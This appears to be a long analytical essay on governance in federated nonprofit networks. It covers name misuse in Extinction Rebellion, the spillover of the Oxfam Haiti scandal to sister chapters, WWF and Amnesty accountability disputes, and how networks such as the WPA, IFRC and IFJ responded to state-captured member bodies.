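The ten points in Extinction Rebellion US's *Principles and Values* are mostly broad commitments, such as welcoming everyone and not blaming individuals. The firmest is non-violence, which an Extinction Rebellion guidance document makes non-negotiable for anyone who uses the name, on the grounds that a breach would endanger the whole international network. The movement thus worries as much as any licensed network that one group's conduct will harm the reputation of the others, but it relies on local groups to police themselves.

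This openness probably helped the movement to spread. Common Home's *Extinction Rebellion* reports that it reached 88 countries within about five years of its first protests. Greenpeace is in about 55, but the comparison makes Extinction Rebellion look stronger than it is, because a Greenpeace organisation has a board and audited accounts, while an Extinction Rebellion group may be a few friends. Fame and good timing must also explain some of the growth.

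In the United States, the open rule soon led to a dispute over who could use the name. Extinction Rebellion US had added a fourth demand to the movement's three international demands. Its *We Demand* calls for a just transition that puts the most vulnerable people first, with indigenous sovereignty and reparations led by and for Black people, Indigenous people, people of colour and poor communities. In 2020 a group called XR America set out to relaunch the movement without that demand. Jonathan Logan, one of its founders, said in Vice's *A Debate Over Racism Has Split One of the World’s Most Famous Climate Groups* that "we don't have time to argue about social justice" and argued that no other cause would matter if climate change went unsolved.

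XR America then emailed the more than 46,000 people on the older group's list to ask for recruits and money. In *XR US National Team's Statement on XR America* (2020), Extinction Rebellion US told supporters that nobody had consented to this email and that XR America was a splinter group with no place in the global movement.

On a literal reading of the rules, XR America had a fair claim to the name. It had dropped a demand that appears in neither the international movement's demands nor its ten principles. The older group could reply that one of the principles commits everybody to breaking down hierarchies of power, which is hard to do in America while ignoring race. Both sides could cite the principle of welcoming everyone, the older group on behalf of people whom environmentalists had neglected and XR America on behalf of people whom talk of reparations would put off. An open-name rule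 works badly unless somebody has the job of deciding who is following the principles.

A trademark claim would probably not have helped the older group much. Its own principles invited others to use the name, and an American court might well have asked how the group supervised that use. The email list was more valuable than the name and much easier to protect. A movement can let anyone use its name and still control its mailing lists, passwords and bank accounts.

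In Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's protest, the disputed statement came instead from the international level. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, the movement's international account posted that Western media were brainwashing people into standing with Israel. The German organisation said publicly that the account did not speak for it, that nobody had cleared the post with it and that it disagreed with the content.

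The German chapter needed a rule about who could post from the shared account, and whose agreement those people had to get before taking a position on a war. A name licence would not have helped, because it gives a chapter no control over what the centre publishes. The member organisations of the advocacy body WFM-IGP have control of this kind, since they approve its external policies. Without a rule about who could authorise the posts, it is hard to say whether they were brand misuse.

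### Growth, control and lawsuits

An open movement should expect people to misuse its name. If each group using the Safer Roads name has a 1% chance per year of causing a national embarrassment, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one embarrassment in a year is about 26% with 30 licensed chapters. With 1,000 open groups it is practically certain. Even if each open group's risk were only 0.1%, the chance would be about 63%.

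Outsiders who know that anyone can use a name have less reason to blame everyone for one group's mistake, but the name also gives them less reason to trust any particular group. An open name may therefore suit a movement whose power comes from getting large numbers of people onto the streets. A campaign that depends on lawmakers believing its crash statistics has more to lose, because a false report from any group could discredit all the others.

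Some activists object that legal threats against people on the same side harm a movement more than misuse of the name does. The three disputes give them a good deal of support. Vancouver sued for control and ended up without the name outside Canada, the French doctors lost their case, and Freecycle lost its trademarks.

Freecycle also sued Tim Oey, an activist who opposed its efforts to trademark "freecycle", and obtained an injunction against him. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in September 2007, according to the Digital Media Law Project, partly because Oey was expressing an opinion, which trademark law does not restrain. Callahan noted that Freecycle's founder had not coined the word.

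However, these cases are a skewed sample, because a dispute resolved by a lawyer's letter produces no court judgment and rarely appears in histories. Vancouver's lawsuit also helped bring about a settlement after a year of persuasion had failed, though not on the terms Vancouver wanted.

A network that threatens to sue over its name will probably meet more opposition if the targets are sincere volunteers than if the target is an impostor collecting donations. Such impostors have few defenders, and McTaggart raised their scams with Weyler in 1979 as one reason for putting the name under international control. Volunteers who have fallen out with the centre are likely to have friends throughout the network, and a lawsuit gives them an audience for their complaints.

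With volunteers, it makes sense to start with measures that cost less than legal action. The centre can remove a group from its directory, cut off its access to mailing lists, offer arbitration, or say publicly that the group does not speak for the movement. But some people who saw the group's original statement will miss the public denial, and the group can carry on as before. If a group turns to fraud or violence, the network may need a court order quickly. It is much more likely to get one if it registered the name and supervised the people using it beforehand.

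## How one failure damages the rest of the network

A name licence helps protect a network from impostors and former members, but it does little about staff misconduct in a chapter in good standing. The best-documented case is Oxfam GB, the British chapter of the anti-poverty confederation Oxfam. Some of its staff in Haiti paid for sex after the earthquake of January 2010. The chapter investigated in 2011 and told the public very little about its findings. When a newspaper published the details in February 2018, donors also left Oxfam chapters in Hong Kong, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, although the staff involved had worked for the British chapter.

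### What Oxfam GB knew in 2011

Managers had a chance to act in 2010. UK Parliament's *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector* includes evidence about this from Barbara Stocking, then Oxfam GB's chief executive. That June, managers gave one employee in Haiti a final warning after women on the international staff complained of sexual harassment. In December the country director heard a further allegation, that the same man was bringing prostitutes into Oxfam's accommodation. He consulted the local human resources manager and took no action. By September 2011 both managers had lost their jobs in the same affair. Oxfam GB had dismissed the human resources manager, and the country director had resigned after admitting to investigators that he had paid for sex himself, which he later denied.

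A whistle-blower alerted senior managers in Britain in 2011, and they sent out an investigation team at once. Oxfam GB dismissed four people and allowed three to resign. It kept the country director in post for a short time. According to Stocking, some of the staff under investigation had intimidated others, and the team thought it needed his cooperation. She also wanted to keep the aid programme running. The intimidation included physical threats against a witness by three employees, according to the South China Morning Post's *Oxfam Hong Kong loses 715 donors worth over HK$1.1 million a year*.

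The investigation was weakest on whether any of the victims were children. ITV News' *Oxfam 'mismanaged' sexual abuse claims in wake of Haiti earthquake* (2019) describes allegations that girls of 12 or 13 were among them. The investigators found nothing to substantiate claims about minors, but DW's *Staff bullied witness* quotes them admitting that they could not rule it out. Stocking later accepted that they could have pursued the question further with the women, but said they had enough evidence at the time to remove the men and did not want to put the work in Haiti at more risk.

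Oxfam GB then gave different audiences different amounts of information. On 5 August 2011 it told the public only that it was investigating "misconduct" (Oxfam 2011). It wrote to Britain's aid ministry, a major donor, three times in August and September. Ministers told Parliament in 2018 that none of the letters mentioned sex, and that Oxfam had assured the ministry that no beneficiaries were involved. Oxfam GB told the charity regulator more, reporting "inappropriate sexual behaviour, bullying, harassment and intimidation", but not the allegations about minors. On 29 August the regulator replied that it had no concerns.

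In her defence, Stocking said that lawyers had warned against naming the type of misconduct because the men might sue for defamation. She also pointed out that the letters offered more information on request, and that some other donors had asked for it while the ministry had not. This explains a vague press release fairly well, but it explains less well why a report to the regulator left out the allegations about children. The assurance about beneficiaries is also hard to defend, since the investigators had not established how old all the women were.

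The men could also move to other agencies. Local law prevented Oxfam's office in Haiti from giving bad references, so Oxfam GB sent all reference requests to a manager in Britain, who could say that Oxfam GB would not employ them again. One dismissed man still found work with another agency because another dismissed man had given him a reference in Oxfam's name. Oxfam had removed him from its staff after an investigation, but the next agency had no reliable way to find out why.

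### Thirteen days of headlines

*The Times* published the story on 9 February 2018, after receiving a leaked copy of Oxfam's internal report. Oxfam GB's communications director later admitted that the charity had expected a "weekend story". According to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018), the story led the news for 13 days in a row, until a snowstorm replaced it.

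Donors reacted to the Oxfam Haiti scandal within hours. UK Fundraising's *Direct debits cancelled as Oxfam Haiti scandal gathers pace* (2018) reported that 1,270 people cancelled their regular donations between the Saturday and the Monday, compared with about 600 in a normal month. After ten days the number was about 7,000. Retention among people who had given for more than five years fell from its normal 99.6% to 96% in February, so about ten times as many of them left as usual. Cancellations stayed above normal through May, although the fundraisers had assumed in March that everyone who was going to leave had left. Devex's *Oxfam to begin 16m cuts with office and support functions* reported that the charity had lost one in ten of its regular donors.

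Oxfam GB's income excluding legacies fell by about £29.5 million, or 7%, in the year to March 2019. Regular giving fell by a tenth, from £52.2 million to £47 million, according to Civil Society's *Legacy boost sees Oxfam income increase despite 'our most difficult year'* (2019). Total income still rose from £427.2 million to £434.1 million, but only because legacies tripled to £54.4 million.

Institutions withdrew far more money than individual donors did. Oxfam GB's *Annual Report & Accounts 2018/19* (2019) shows that income from governments, UN agencies and similar bodies fell by £23.4 million, including £16.5 million from the UN's humanitarian agencies. The scandal was only one cause of the decline. There were fewer major emergencies to raise money for that year, and Oxfam GB had agreed to stop applying for new British government grants while the regulator investigated. But it told supporters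 that political fallout had limited its access to institutional funding and would probably continue to. It made 111.5 full-time posts redundant. Income, excluding legacies, fell by another £30 million the following year.

### The regulator's verdict

The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into Oxfam GB in February 2018 and published its findings in June 2019, after considering more than 7,000 pieces of evidence. It found that the charity had not adequately followed up whether victims in Haiti were minors, had not reported allegations of child abuse, and appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior staff. Oxfam GB's reports to donors and the regulator had not been "as full and frank" as they should have been. The Commission thought the charity's wish to protect its reputation and relationships with donors had at times influenced what it disclosed.

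In the half of its inquiry that did not concern Haiti, the regulator found that Oxfam GB had spent too little on protecting people from abuse between 2015 and 2017, and that as late as 2017 it had not delivered the extra resources it had promised. The regulator concluded that some of the failings amounted to mismanagement, issued an official warning and ordered the trustees to produce an action plan.

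The Charity Commission said it had found no evidence of a cover-up, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019). Oxfam's former leaders accepted that their efforts had been insufficient but stressed that in 2011 they had investigated immediately and announced the dismissals. Andrew Hind, a former chief executive of the Commission, argued in *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam* that Oxfam's leaders "got far more right than they got wrong" and that the facts in the inquiry report did not justify its damning conclusions.

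Hind has a point about 2011. Few charities at that time would have sent investigators, dismissed staff and issued a press release within weeks, and the regulator had raised no objection to what it was told. His defence is less convincing for the years that followed, when the charity's safeguarding staff did not get the resources they were asking for.

### What the other chapters lost

Chapters elsewhere began losing donors in the same month. Oxfam Hong Kong counted 715 cancellations in 11 days. The Spanish chapter, Oxfam Intermón, had lost more than 1,200 members by 14 February, according to thinkSPAIN's *Oxfam Intermón Spain loses members over sex abuse scandal* (2018). In VRT NWS's *Former Oxfam Head of Mission is lying*, the head of Oxfam Belgium put that chapter's losses at 350. NL Times' *Oxfam Novib sees sharp drop in support after underage prostitution allegations* reports that more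 than 700 people left the Dutch chapter, but gives no total for comparison.

| Chapter | Donors lost | Donors before | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hong Kong | 715 | 110,000 | 0.65% |
| Spain | 1,200 | 193,000 | 0.62% |
| Belgium | 350 | 150,000 | 0.23% |

These shares are small next to the 4% of long-standing donors who left Oxfam GB that February, and they include some people who would have cancelled anyway. If donors in Hong Kong normally left at the rate of Oxfam GB's most loyal ones, about 170 would have left in any 11 days, so the scandal would account for roughly 550 of the cancellations. Newer donors cancel more often, so the true effect was probably smaller. The Spanish chapter seems to have recovered, or at least not to have declined much further. Oxfam Intermón's *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2020) gives 202,998 members and donors, although the chapter may have counted them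 differently.

Oxfam GB's 7,000 early cancellations were about 70% of the total for these five chapters. Losses at Oxfam's remaining chapters would lower that share, but Oxfam GB still bore a far larger share of the loss than a chapter would in the earlier example of thirty equal chapters. It therefore had a stronger selfish reason to take care, yet it underspent on safeguarding, which suggests that its managers misjudged the risk.

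Even a small loss was unfair to the other chapters. Oxfam Hong Kong received no regular funding from chapters abroad. It had given the British chapter HK$34.4 million in 2016–17 and was now losing donors worth HK$1.1 million a year because of that chapter's staff.

The chapters also had to decide how closely to identify with Oxfam GB in public. Hong Kong's apologised but attributed the misdeeds to "a small number of employees of Oxfam Great Britain", a response that protects the chapter. The Dutch spokesman talked about people "in our ranks" who did not belong there, and said he understood donors who left. His response protects the idea of a single Oxfam. The donor counts are too rough to show which approach worked better.

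### Do scandals spread to other charities?

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviews the research on such cases, including work on trust, donations, governance and apologies. For a network, the most important questions in this research are whether people distinguish the guilty organisation from similar ones and whether an organisation can limit the damage by admitting what it did.

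In *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?*, Willems and Faulk found in an experiment that voluntarily disclosing a scandal did not effectively reduce the drop in people's intention to donate. Many fundraisers believe that disclosure limits the damage, and some studies of charities' administrative records support that belief. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actual donations. But if the result holds, a chapter that reports its own failure should expect little benefit from doing so, and a network can't rely on chapters' self-interest to get failures disclosed.

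Supporters don't all react to a scandal in the same way. A survey of 415 volunteers in Germany, summarised by ERNOP (2026), found that a scandal's moral seriousness affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their volunteering. The researchers were interested in forms of reasoning such as "moral decoupling", or judging the misconduct separately from the value of the organisation's work. Volunteers may find this easier than donors who know only the logo, because volunteers know their own branch and colleagues. If so, a chapter with many active members is better protected against reputational spillover than one with many direct-debit donors, though the survey did not test this.

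Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* describes a crisis that quickly spread from Oxfam GB to other international organisations. The Oxfam story led journalists and politicians to look for similar failures elsewhere, so some charities suffered because their own mistakes were discovered, which is not spillover in the strict sense. Parliament also questioned Save the Children UK that year over how it had dealt with complaints about its own former chief executive.

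The regulator's surveys show only a small fall in public trust after the scandal. Average trust in charities in England and Wales was 5.7 out of 10 in 2016 and 5.5 in 2018, soon after the story broke. It had fallen five times as much between 2014 and 2016, from 6.7 to 5.7. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of one scandal, and a national average could hide a larger fall for aid agencies, but the surveys give little support to the fear that one chapter's disgrace will ruin the whole sector. Among the organisations in these figures, the damage was greatest at the guilty chapter, much smaller at chapters with the same name, and hard to detect for charities in general.

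### When responsibility is unclear

Everyone agreed that the staff in Haiti worked for Oxfam GB, but responsibility was harder to assign in the conservation network WWF. In March 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that WWF-supported park rangers in Africa and Asia had beaten, tortured and killed people living near the parks. The rangers worked for governments, but WWF had helped to pay, train or equip them. Money for the parks came through several of WWF's national organisations as well as WWF International, the network's centre in Switzerland.

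WWF commissioned an independent panel led by Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In November 2020, the panel reported that it had found no evidence that WWF staff had directed, joined in or encouraged the abuses. But it found that WWF had repeatedly fallen short of its own human rights commitments, and that it was unclear how responsibility for meeting them was divided between WWF International and the national organisations.

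Such a gap can last because each part of the network has a plausible reason to think that someone else should act. Suppose a chapter in a rich country raises money for a park, the centre supervises the local office, and that office works with the rangers every day. The chapter may assume that the centre checks for abuses, while the centre assumes that the chapter did so before it sent the money. The local office hears the complaints but needs the government's permission to work there.

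The public is unlikely to make these distinctions. BuzzFeed's readers saw one panda logo, and a chapter that had never funded a ranger would have struggled to explain that to its members. Unclear responsibility makes spillover worse because no single chapter can take full responsibility for the failure and clear the others.

### When the centre makes the mistake

Damage can also spread from the centre to a chapter. On 4 August 2022, five months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Amnesty International said that Ukrainian forces had endangered civilians by basing themselves in schools, hospitals and residential areas. Its researchers, who worked in three regions between April and July, reported the pattern in 19 towns and villages. Amnesty added that such violations did not justify Russia's indiscriminate attacks.

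Amnesty's Ukrainian office said it had no part in preparing or writing the text. Its head, Oksana Pokalchuk, said the office had objected that the material was incomplete and had asked the centre to give Ukraine's defence ministry more time to reply. Amnesty had sent the ministry its findings on 29 July, six days before publication. Pokalchuk resigned the day after publication, saying Amnesty had produced something that sounded like support for Russia's account of the war. President Zelensky accused the organisation of shifting blame from the aggressor to the victim. Per Wästberg, who had helped found the Swedish chapter in the 1960s, left Amnesty in protest.

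On 7 August Amnesty said it deeply regretted the distress and anger it had caused but fully stood by its findings. It then asked five experts in the laws of war to review the work. *The New York Times* reported their conclusions in April 2023. The experts thought Amnesty was right to examine Ukrainian forces' conduct, since the law binds defenders as well as attackers. But an army defending a town breaks the law only if it fails to take feasible precautions, and they judged that Amnesty had not sufficiently substantiated its claim that Ukraine had broken the law. They also criticised the wording as imprecise and legally questionable in places.

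The error lay mainly in the legal conclusion and in how Amnesty presented it, not in the facts about where soldiers had stayed. The centre's own quality control exists to catch such errors. By 2024, Amnesty was much less defiant than in its first reply and acknowledged problems in the Ukraine work in its working paper on reform.

The Ukrainian office was in a worse position than Oxfam Hong Kong. It had objected to the announcement before publication but still had to face its own public's anger under Amnesty's name during a war. The rules allow the Secretariat to stop a chapter from publishing weak research, but they gave the Ukrainian office no power to delay publication of the Secretariat's research.

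### Which duties would have helped

The most useful rule in Haiti would have been to send every complaint of sexual misconduct to someone outside the country office. The allegation of December 2010 reached the country director and went no further. If the office had been required to pass it to investigators in Britain within a few days, the inquiry could have started months earlier. Members of the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), through which British aid charities hold joint appeals, must now have a clear system for reporting abuse as soon as anyone suspects it, according to DEC's *Oxfam*.

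A report also needs enough detail for someone to act on it. In 2001 researchers for the UN refugee agency and Save the Children UK collected 67 allegations that aid workers and peacekeepers in West Africa had sexually exploited refugee children. Asmita Naik, one of the researchers, told Parliament that the roughly 40 organisations concerned never received the full information. She did give Save the Children UK details of four allegations, and it investigated and dismissed three workers. Most of the others said they had found no basis for the claims, but it would have been hard to find any without names or places.

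Another duty would have required Oxfam GB to tell the regulator what it had failed to establish, as well as what it had proved. "We could not determine whether any of the women were minors" would have been awkward to write in 2011, but it might have prompted the regulator to ask for further investigation while witnesses were still easy to find. If Willems and Faulk are right, this disclosure would not necessarily have kept donors from leaving, but it would have made it much harder to accuse the charity of concealment in 2018, when it was already answering for the misconduct itself.

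The centre and the other chapters also need to know, since they share the risk. They don't need the names of victims or witnesses. A short confidential notice could give the type of misconduct, the number of staff involved and any open questions. A chapter could then check whether it has since hired any of those staff, and prepare an honest answer for its donors.

Common rules can hinder a chapter that wants to improve. The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) describes how Oxfam GB tried to widen the circumstances in which staff must report abuse to the authorities. Because the policy belonged to Oxfam International, Oxfam GB had to wait for the whole confederation to agree. Two changes to the code of conduct needed the same agreement. Networks could avoid this by treating common rules on abuse as a minimum, which any chapter may exceed without permission.

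A duty is also of little use if nobody checks that staff carry it out. An independent assessor found that Oxfam GB had fully completed 69 of the 100 actions it had promised by September 2020. The assessor also found that Oxfam GB had failed to report three serious incidents from between June 2019 and March 2020 to the regulator, even though the regulator was supervising it closely at the time. The cause was human error during a change of procedures. Oxfam GB then agreed to an annual outside audit of its incident reports.

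Publishing the number of cases also helps, if people read the figures sensibly. Oxfam Intermón, with 2,769 staff and volunteers, reported 13 cases of harassment, abuse or exploitation for 2018–19. Oxfam GB's safeguarding team received 80 reports that year, down from 155. Oxfam GB's *Oxfam thanks public for continued support during a challenging year* attributes the fall to an earlier appeal for survivors to come forward, which had brought in many old cases. A chapter with no reports may have well-behaved staff or a complaints line that nobody trusts, so a centre should probably look into it before the chapter with 80.

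For each park, WWF should have named in advance one part of the network to be responsible for investigating reports of abuse, with the power to suspend funding no matter who had raised the money. Villagers also needed a way to complain without going through the office that worked with the rangers. WWF has since set up an independent ombudsperson, as the panel recommended.

Amnesty could have required the centre to show the draft to the national office before publication, answer its objections in writing, and send any disputed legal conclusion to an outside expert. A full veto would go too far, because a national office may be under pressure from its government or share its public's view of a war, and Amnesty Israel has also rejected the centre's findings about its own country. A right to a written answer would be enough to slow down a bad text. The five experts needed months to review the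 Ukraine announcement, but one of them could probably have spotted the unsupported legal claim in an afternoon.

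## When a government or funder controls a chapter

A national office that disputes the centre's findings about a war may know its country better than the centre does, or it may be repeating its government's position out of fear, dependence or conviction. A network that can't tell the difference will silence honest chapters or endorse government positions.

### Four routes to capture

A government can take over a chapter directly by choosing its leaders or intimidating them. The usual signs are elections with one candidate, leaders who move between the chapter and the ministries, and official pressure on rival organisations while the chapter works undisturbed.

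Being created by law is weaker evidence of an organisation's capture than it looks. ICNL's *State Involvement in NGO Representative Bodies* (2026), a study by specialists in the law on non-governmental organisations (NGOs), compared the national bodies that represent NGOs in eight countries. In Uzbekistan, government decrees approve the body's staffing, salaries and structure, and NGOs said they were not invited to its assemblies. A law also created Ethiopia's council and requires every registered NGO to belong to it. Yet when several NGOs faced suspension in 2022 during the Tigray war, the council publicly expressed concern, and the state regulator credited it with helping to lift four suspensions. Sierra Leone's association began in 1994 as a voluntary coalition, but it reportedly defended changes to registration fees that some NGOs had expected it to oppose.

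A body's behavior when its members and the state want different things is better evidence than its origins. The study drew on 127 respondents, about sixteen per country, so it is more useful for showing how state control works than for showing how common it is.

A funder can control a chapter through money without any power of appointment. Suppose a chapter of Safer Roads, the invented campaign, spends €600,000 a year, receives €400,000 of that from the transport ministry and has €100,000 in reserve. If the ministry stopped paying, the chapter would run out of money in three months. Anyone can calculate this from the annual accounts, but the calculation doesn't show whether the ministry uses its power over the chapter. Proving capture requires evidence of an instruction from the funder, or of a change of position that followed the money and that the chapter can't otherwise explain. Nobody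 produced such proof about the companies that funded Transparency International's former American chapter.

The Civil Alliance of Kazakhstan, which relies heavily on state contracts and grants, comes closer to being controlled through its funding. ICNL's researchers found that it had supported burdensome rules on reporting foreign funding, which some respondents thought went against the interests of NGOs. Money may not fully explain this, because the alliance's current and previous leaders had held senior government posts. Several NGOs thought Tanzania's council also passed on the state's priorities, although it gets no direct money from the government budget.

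An organised faction can also join a chapter and win its elections. Outsiders may notice a rush of new members before a vote, a branch founded by another organisation's activists, or two committees that each claim to be in charge. But new members who win a vote may simply have persuaded people. To call it capture, the centre needs evidence that an outside body recruited them, paid their fees or told them how to vote. In June 2025 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2025) described rival committees and party politics in the internal elections of the Nepal Red Cross. It asked Nepal's government for help, and the government promised an independent committee and new elections within two months. That may have been the only practical remedy, but it gave the government a large part in deciding how a supposedly independent chapter would elect its leaders.

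The hardest case is a chapter that sincerely sympathises with its own country's side in a conflict. This isn't strictly capture, because no outside interest controls the chapter's decisions, but its statements may be identical to a captured chapter's. The centre can ask whether the chapter ever criticises its own government, whether members who dissent keep their positions, and whether its objections rest on facts that others can check. Amnesty's Ukrainian office does well on the last question, because a neutral outsider could have assessed its objections to the 2022 announcement.

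Some support for the national side is also normal, though supplying soldiers with drones would go beyond that. The political scientist David Forsythe told Novaya Gazeta Europe (*Crossing the line*, 2024) that the American Red Cross had helped soldiers' families during the Vietnam and Iraq wars without reprimand.

### The psychiatrists and the Soviet Union

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national psychiatric societies, took eighteen years to decide what to do about its Soviet member. Soviet courts were sending some dissidents to psychiatric hospitals, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed slow form of the illness whose symptoms could include a stubborn wish to reform society. A court could order indefinite treatment without hearing the defendant. The interior ministry, which also ran the police, controlled the special hospitals for patients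 the state considered dangerous.

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent about 150 pages of documents on such cases to the West and asked psychiatrists there to judge the diagnoses. The WPA's congress in Mexico City that year took no action. Soviet authorities soon imprisoned Bukovsky. A Soviet psychiatrist, Marat Vartanyan, sat on the WPA's executive committee for much of the decade.

Moscow psychiatrists used an unusually broad concept of schizophrenia, which gave the Soviet society a serious defence. When the World Health Organization compared nine centres around the world, it found that those in Moscow and Washington applied the diagnosis more widely than the other seven. Some Soviet doctors probably believed their diagnoses. But a broad concept of schizophrenia can't explain why patients' symptoms so often came to light after a protest, or why the state punished people who checked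 the diagnoses. Anatoly Koryagin, a psychiatrist in Kharkiv, examined dissidents for an unofficial commission in Moscow and found no illness that justified confining them. In 1981 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. His sentence was better evidence of state control than any argument about symptoms, because it showed that the state punished a psychiatrist for disagreeing.

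At its 1977 congress in Honolulu, the WPA's assembly voted 90 to 88 to condemn the political abuse of psychiatry in the Soviet Union. Larger societies had more votes, so a different voting system could easily have reversed the result. The congress also adopted a code of ethics, the Declaration of Hawaii, and agreed to set up a committee to review complaints. The Soviet society refused to recognise the committee but remained a full member.

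By early 1983 several societies, including the British and American ones, wanted the next congress to suspend or expel the Soviet society. It avoided a formal verdict by resigning a few months before the congress could vote. The Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and Cuban societies also left. The delegates who met in Vienna that July still set terms for the Soviet society's return, asking first for sincere cooperation and concrete evidence of improvement.

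The improvement came under Mikhail Gorbachev. The authorities released many of the dissidents, and in 1988 they moved the special hospitals from the interior ministry to the health ministry. The next year they let a delegation of American psychiatrists interview current and former patients. At the Athens congress in October 1989, the Soviet delegation acknowledged that psychiatrists had abused their profession for political reasons. The assembly readmitted the society on the understanding that the WPA would send a team to inspect conditions and could consider suspension if the abuse continued. It also admitted a new Independent Psychiatric Association from Moscow, so the official society could no longer claim to be the only representative of Soviet psychiatry.

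The WPA can't take much credit for the releases, since Gorbachev was freeing political prisoners of all kinds. It can take more credit for the acknowledgement of abuse, because Soviet psychiatrists had denied the abuse for nearly two decades and then admitted it in front of an assembly that had set conditions for their return.

### The Belarus Red Cross

A national Red Cross society has to work with its government as an auxiliary to the public authorities, but the movement's Fundamental Principles also require it to be neutral and independent. According to IFRC's *Final Report Belarus* (2026), the Belarus Red Cross signed a cooperation agreement in July 2023 with the foreign, interior and emergency ministries and the border committee. The agreement was meant to speed up help in migration emergencies, and on its own it is weak evidence that the government controls the society.

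The conduct of the society's secretary general, Dzmitry Shautsou, was much harder to defend. He appeared in military fatigues bearing the Z symbol of Russia's invasion, and he confirmed on national television that the Belarus Red Cross was involved in bringing children from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine to Belarus. According to Pozirk's *Belarusian Red Cross suspended from international federation*, he suggested on a state channel on 20 July 2023 that Russia should consider nuclear strikes on Western countries.

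IFRC opened an investigation and advised Shautsou to step down while it lasted. TASS's *International Red Cross urges head of Belarus branch to step down* reports that the society had re-elected him by September. The investigators had no access to Luhansk and Donetsk, according to Charter 97's *International Red Cross Demands To Dismiss Lukashist Shautsou* (2023). They still found that he had breached the Fundamental Principles, misused the emblem and broken the federation's integrity policy. Pozirk reported that they also found him solely responsible and found that he had acted without the society's agreement.

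On 3 October IFRC's board gave the society until 30 November to dismiss Shautsou. The society kept him, and IFRC announced the society's suspension on 1 December. The society lost its membership rights and could receive no new IFRC funding. Shautsou called the decision political. IFRC told Novaya Gazeta Europe that it had only ever suspended three national societies, and Forsythe said the earlier suspensions had concerned administrative or financial problems.

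The finding that Shautsou acted alone made this look like one man's misconduct, which an independent society could have dealt with by replacing him. The society's refusal to do so is therefore better evidence of capture than anything he said on television. It isn't conclusive, because his colleagues may have agreed with him or resented an order from Geneva. But the demand was a good test because it was specific, it had a deadline, and complying would have done an independent society much less harm than losing its membership.

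The suspension also put aid at risk. IFRC reported funding constraints and difficulty maintaining help for people who had fled Ukraine. IFRC spent about CHF 3 million of the CHF 6.4 million it had sought for Belarus. Only the last three months of the two-year operation came after the suspension, so other causes must explain most of the gap.

The society had apparently not regained its membership by June 2026, when Reform.news' *Belarus and IFRC Discuss Joint Action Plan* mentioned the suspension. IFRC has meanwhile kept working with the Belarusian government. They discussed their joint action plan for 2026 when an IFRC vice-president visited Minsk that July, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Belarus' *Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of Belarus I.Sekreta meets Vice-President of IFRC* (2026). The society also has joint projects with Rossotrudnichestvo, a Russian state agency.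 The state newspaper made those projects its headline when the society celebrated its 105th anniversary at a Minsk truck factory in September (Курдо (2026), *Представитель Россотрудничества в Беларуси*).

### The journalists' federation

The International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) had 189 member unions and associations in early 2023, including the Russian Union of Journalists and two in Ukraine. In October 2022 the Russian union set up branches in the four Ukrainian regions that Russia had just annexed. It later presented the branches as protection for the journalists working there.

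The union also showed signs of state control. It expelled Georgii Chentemirov, the former chair of its Karelia branch, and a colleague after the Russian state labelled them foreign agents, he told The Barents Observer (*Russian Union of Journalists expelled from the International Federation of Journalists*). When police searched the newspaper Novaya Gazeta in April 2026 and arrested a columnist, the union's chairman, Vladimir Solovyov, said that people who had broken the law must answer for it. Moscow prosecutors had earlier sought to close a smaller independent union, according to CPJ's *Russian authorities move to shutter journalist union JMWU over Ukraine war content* (2022). Chentemirov is not a neutral source on the union that expelled him, but outsiders can check his expulsion and Solovyov's remark.

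IFJ did not have to prove any of this. Its executive committee ordered an investigation of the new branches, and in February 2023 it suspended the union for opening them and refusing to reconsider. The branches were public and on the territory of two other members. In October 2023, the International Olympic Committee used a similar rule against Russia's Olympic committee, just a week after that committee took in sports bodies from the same four regions, according to DW's *Olympics* (2023). A rule about territory lets a network act on an undisputed fact instead of arguing about who controls a chapter.

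A network may apply such a rule inconsistently. According to a report archived by News Sniffer, Solovyov pointed out that IFJ had not objected to his union's earlier branch in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. This suggests that IFJ missed a chance to object eight years earlier, though it doesn't excuse the four new branches.

On 31 January 2023, three weeks before the suspension, the Danish, Finnish, Icelandic and Norwegian unions gave notice that they would leave IFJ. Russia was only one of their complaints. They had for years accused IFJ of undemocratic practices and opaque funding, according to AP's *Nordic unions leaving international media body over Russia* (2023). They were particularly unhappy about the 2022 congress in Oman, where the press has little freedom. VOA's *Nordic Unions to Quit Global Journalists' Body IFJ, Citing 'Corruptive Activity'* (2023) cites figures that the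 Finnish union obtained from IFJ, which showed that Omani ministries, companies and the local journalists' association had paid as much as €745,000 of the €778,000 cost.

IFJ (2023) rejected the allegations of corruption as defamatory and said that all its members received its audited accounts. It also noted that the congress had unanimously passed a Norwegian motion on press freedom in Oman, which is reasonable evidence that the hosts did not control the debate. Still, the IFJ let its hosts pay about 96% of the cost of the congress, its highest meeting, so it is in a weak position to warn chapters about depending on a single funder.

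Dag Idar Tryggestad, leader of the Norwegian union Norsk Journalistlag, said that only resignation could save IFJ by forcing it to change. The investigation in the Russian case was already under way and IFJ had set the date of the decisive meeting, so the resignations did not start the case. They may have had more effect on how the federation was run. Dutch, Belgian and Swiss unions and one of the German unions had also left by the time of the Paris congress in May 2026, according to Norsk Journalistlag's *SAK 05 IFJ etter arets kongress* (2026). That congress made extensive changes to the statutes. It also asked the executive committee to contact the unions that had left and to prevent favouritism between members, according to Norsk Journalistlag's *SAK 05.01 Vedtektsendringer IFJ vedlegg* (2026).

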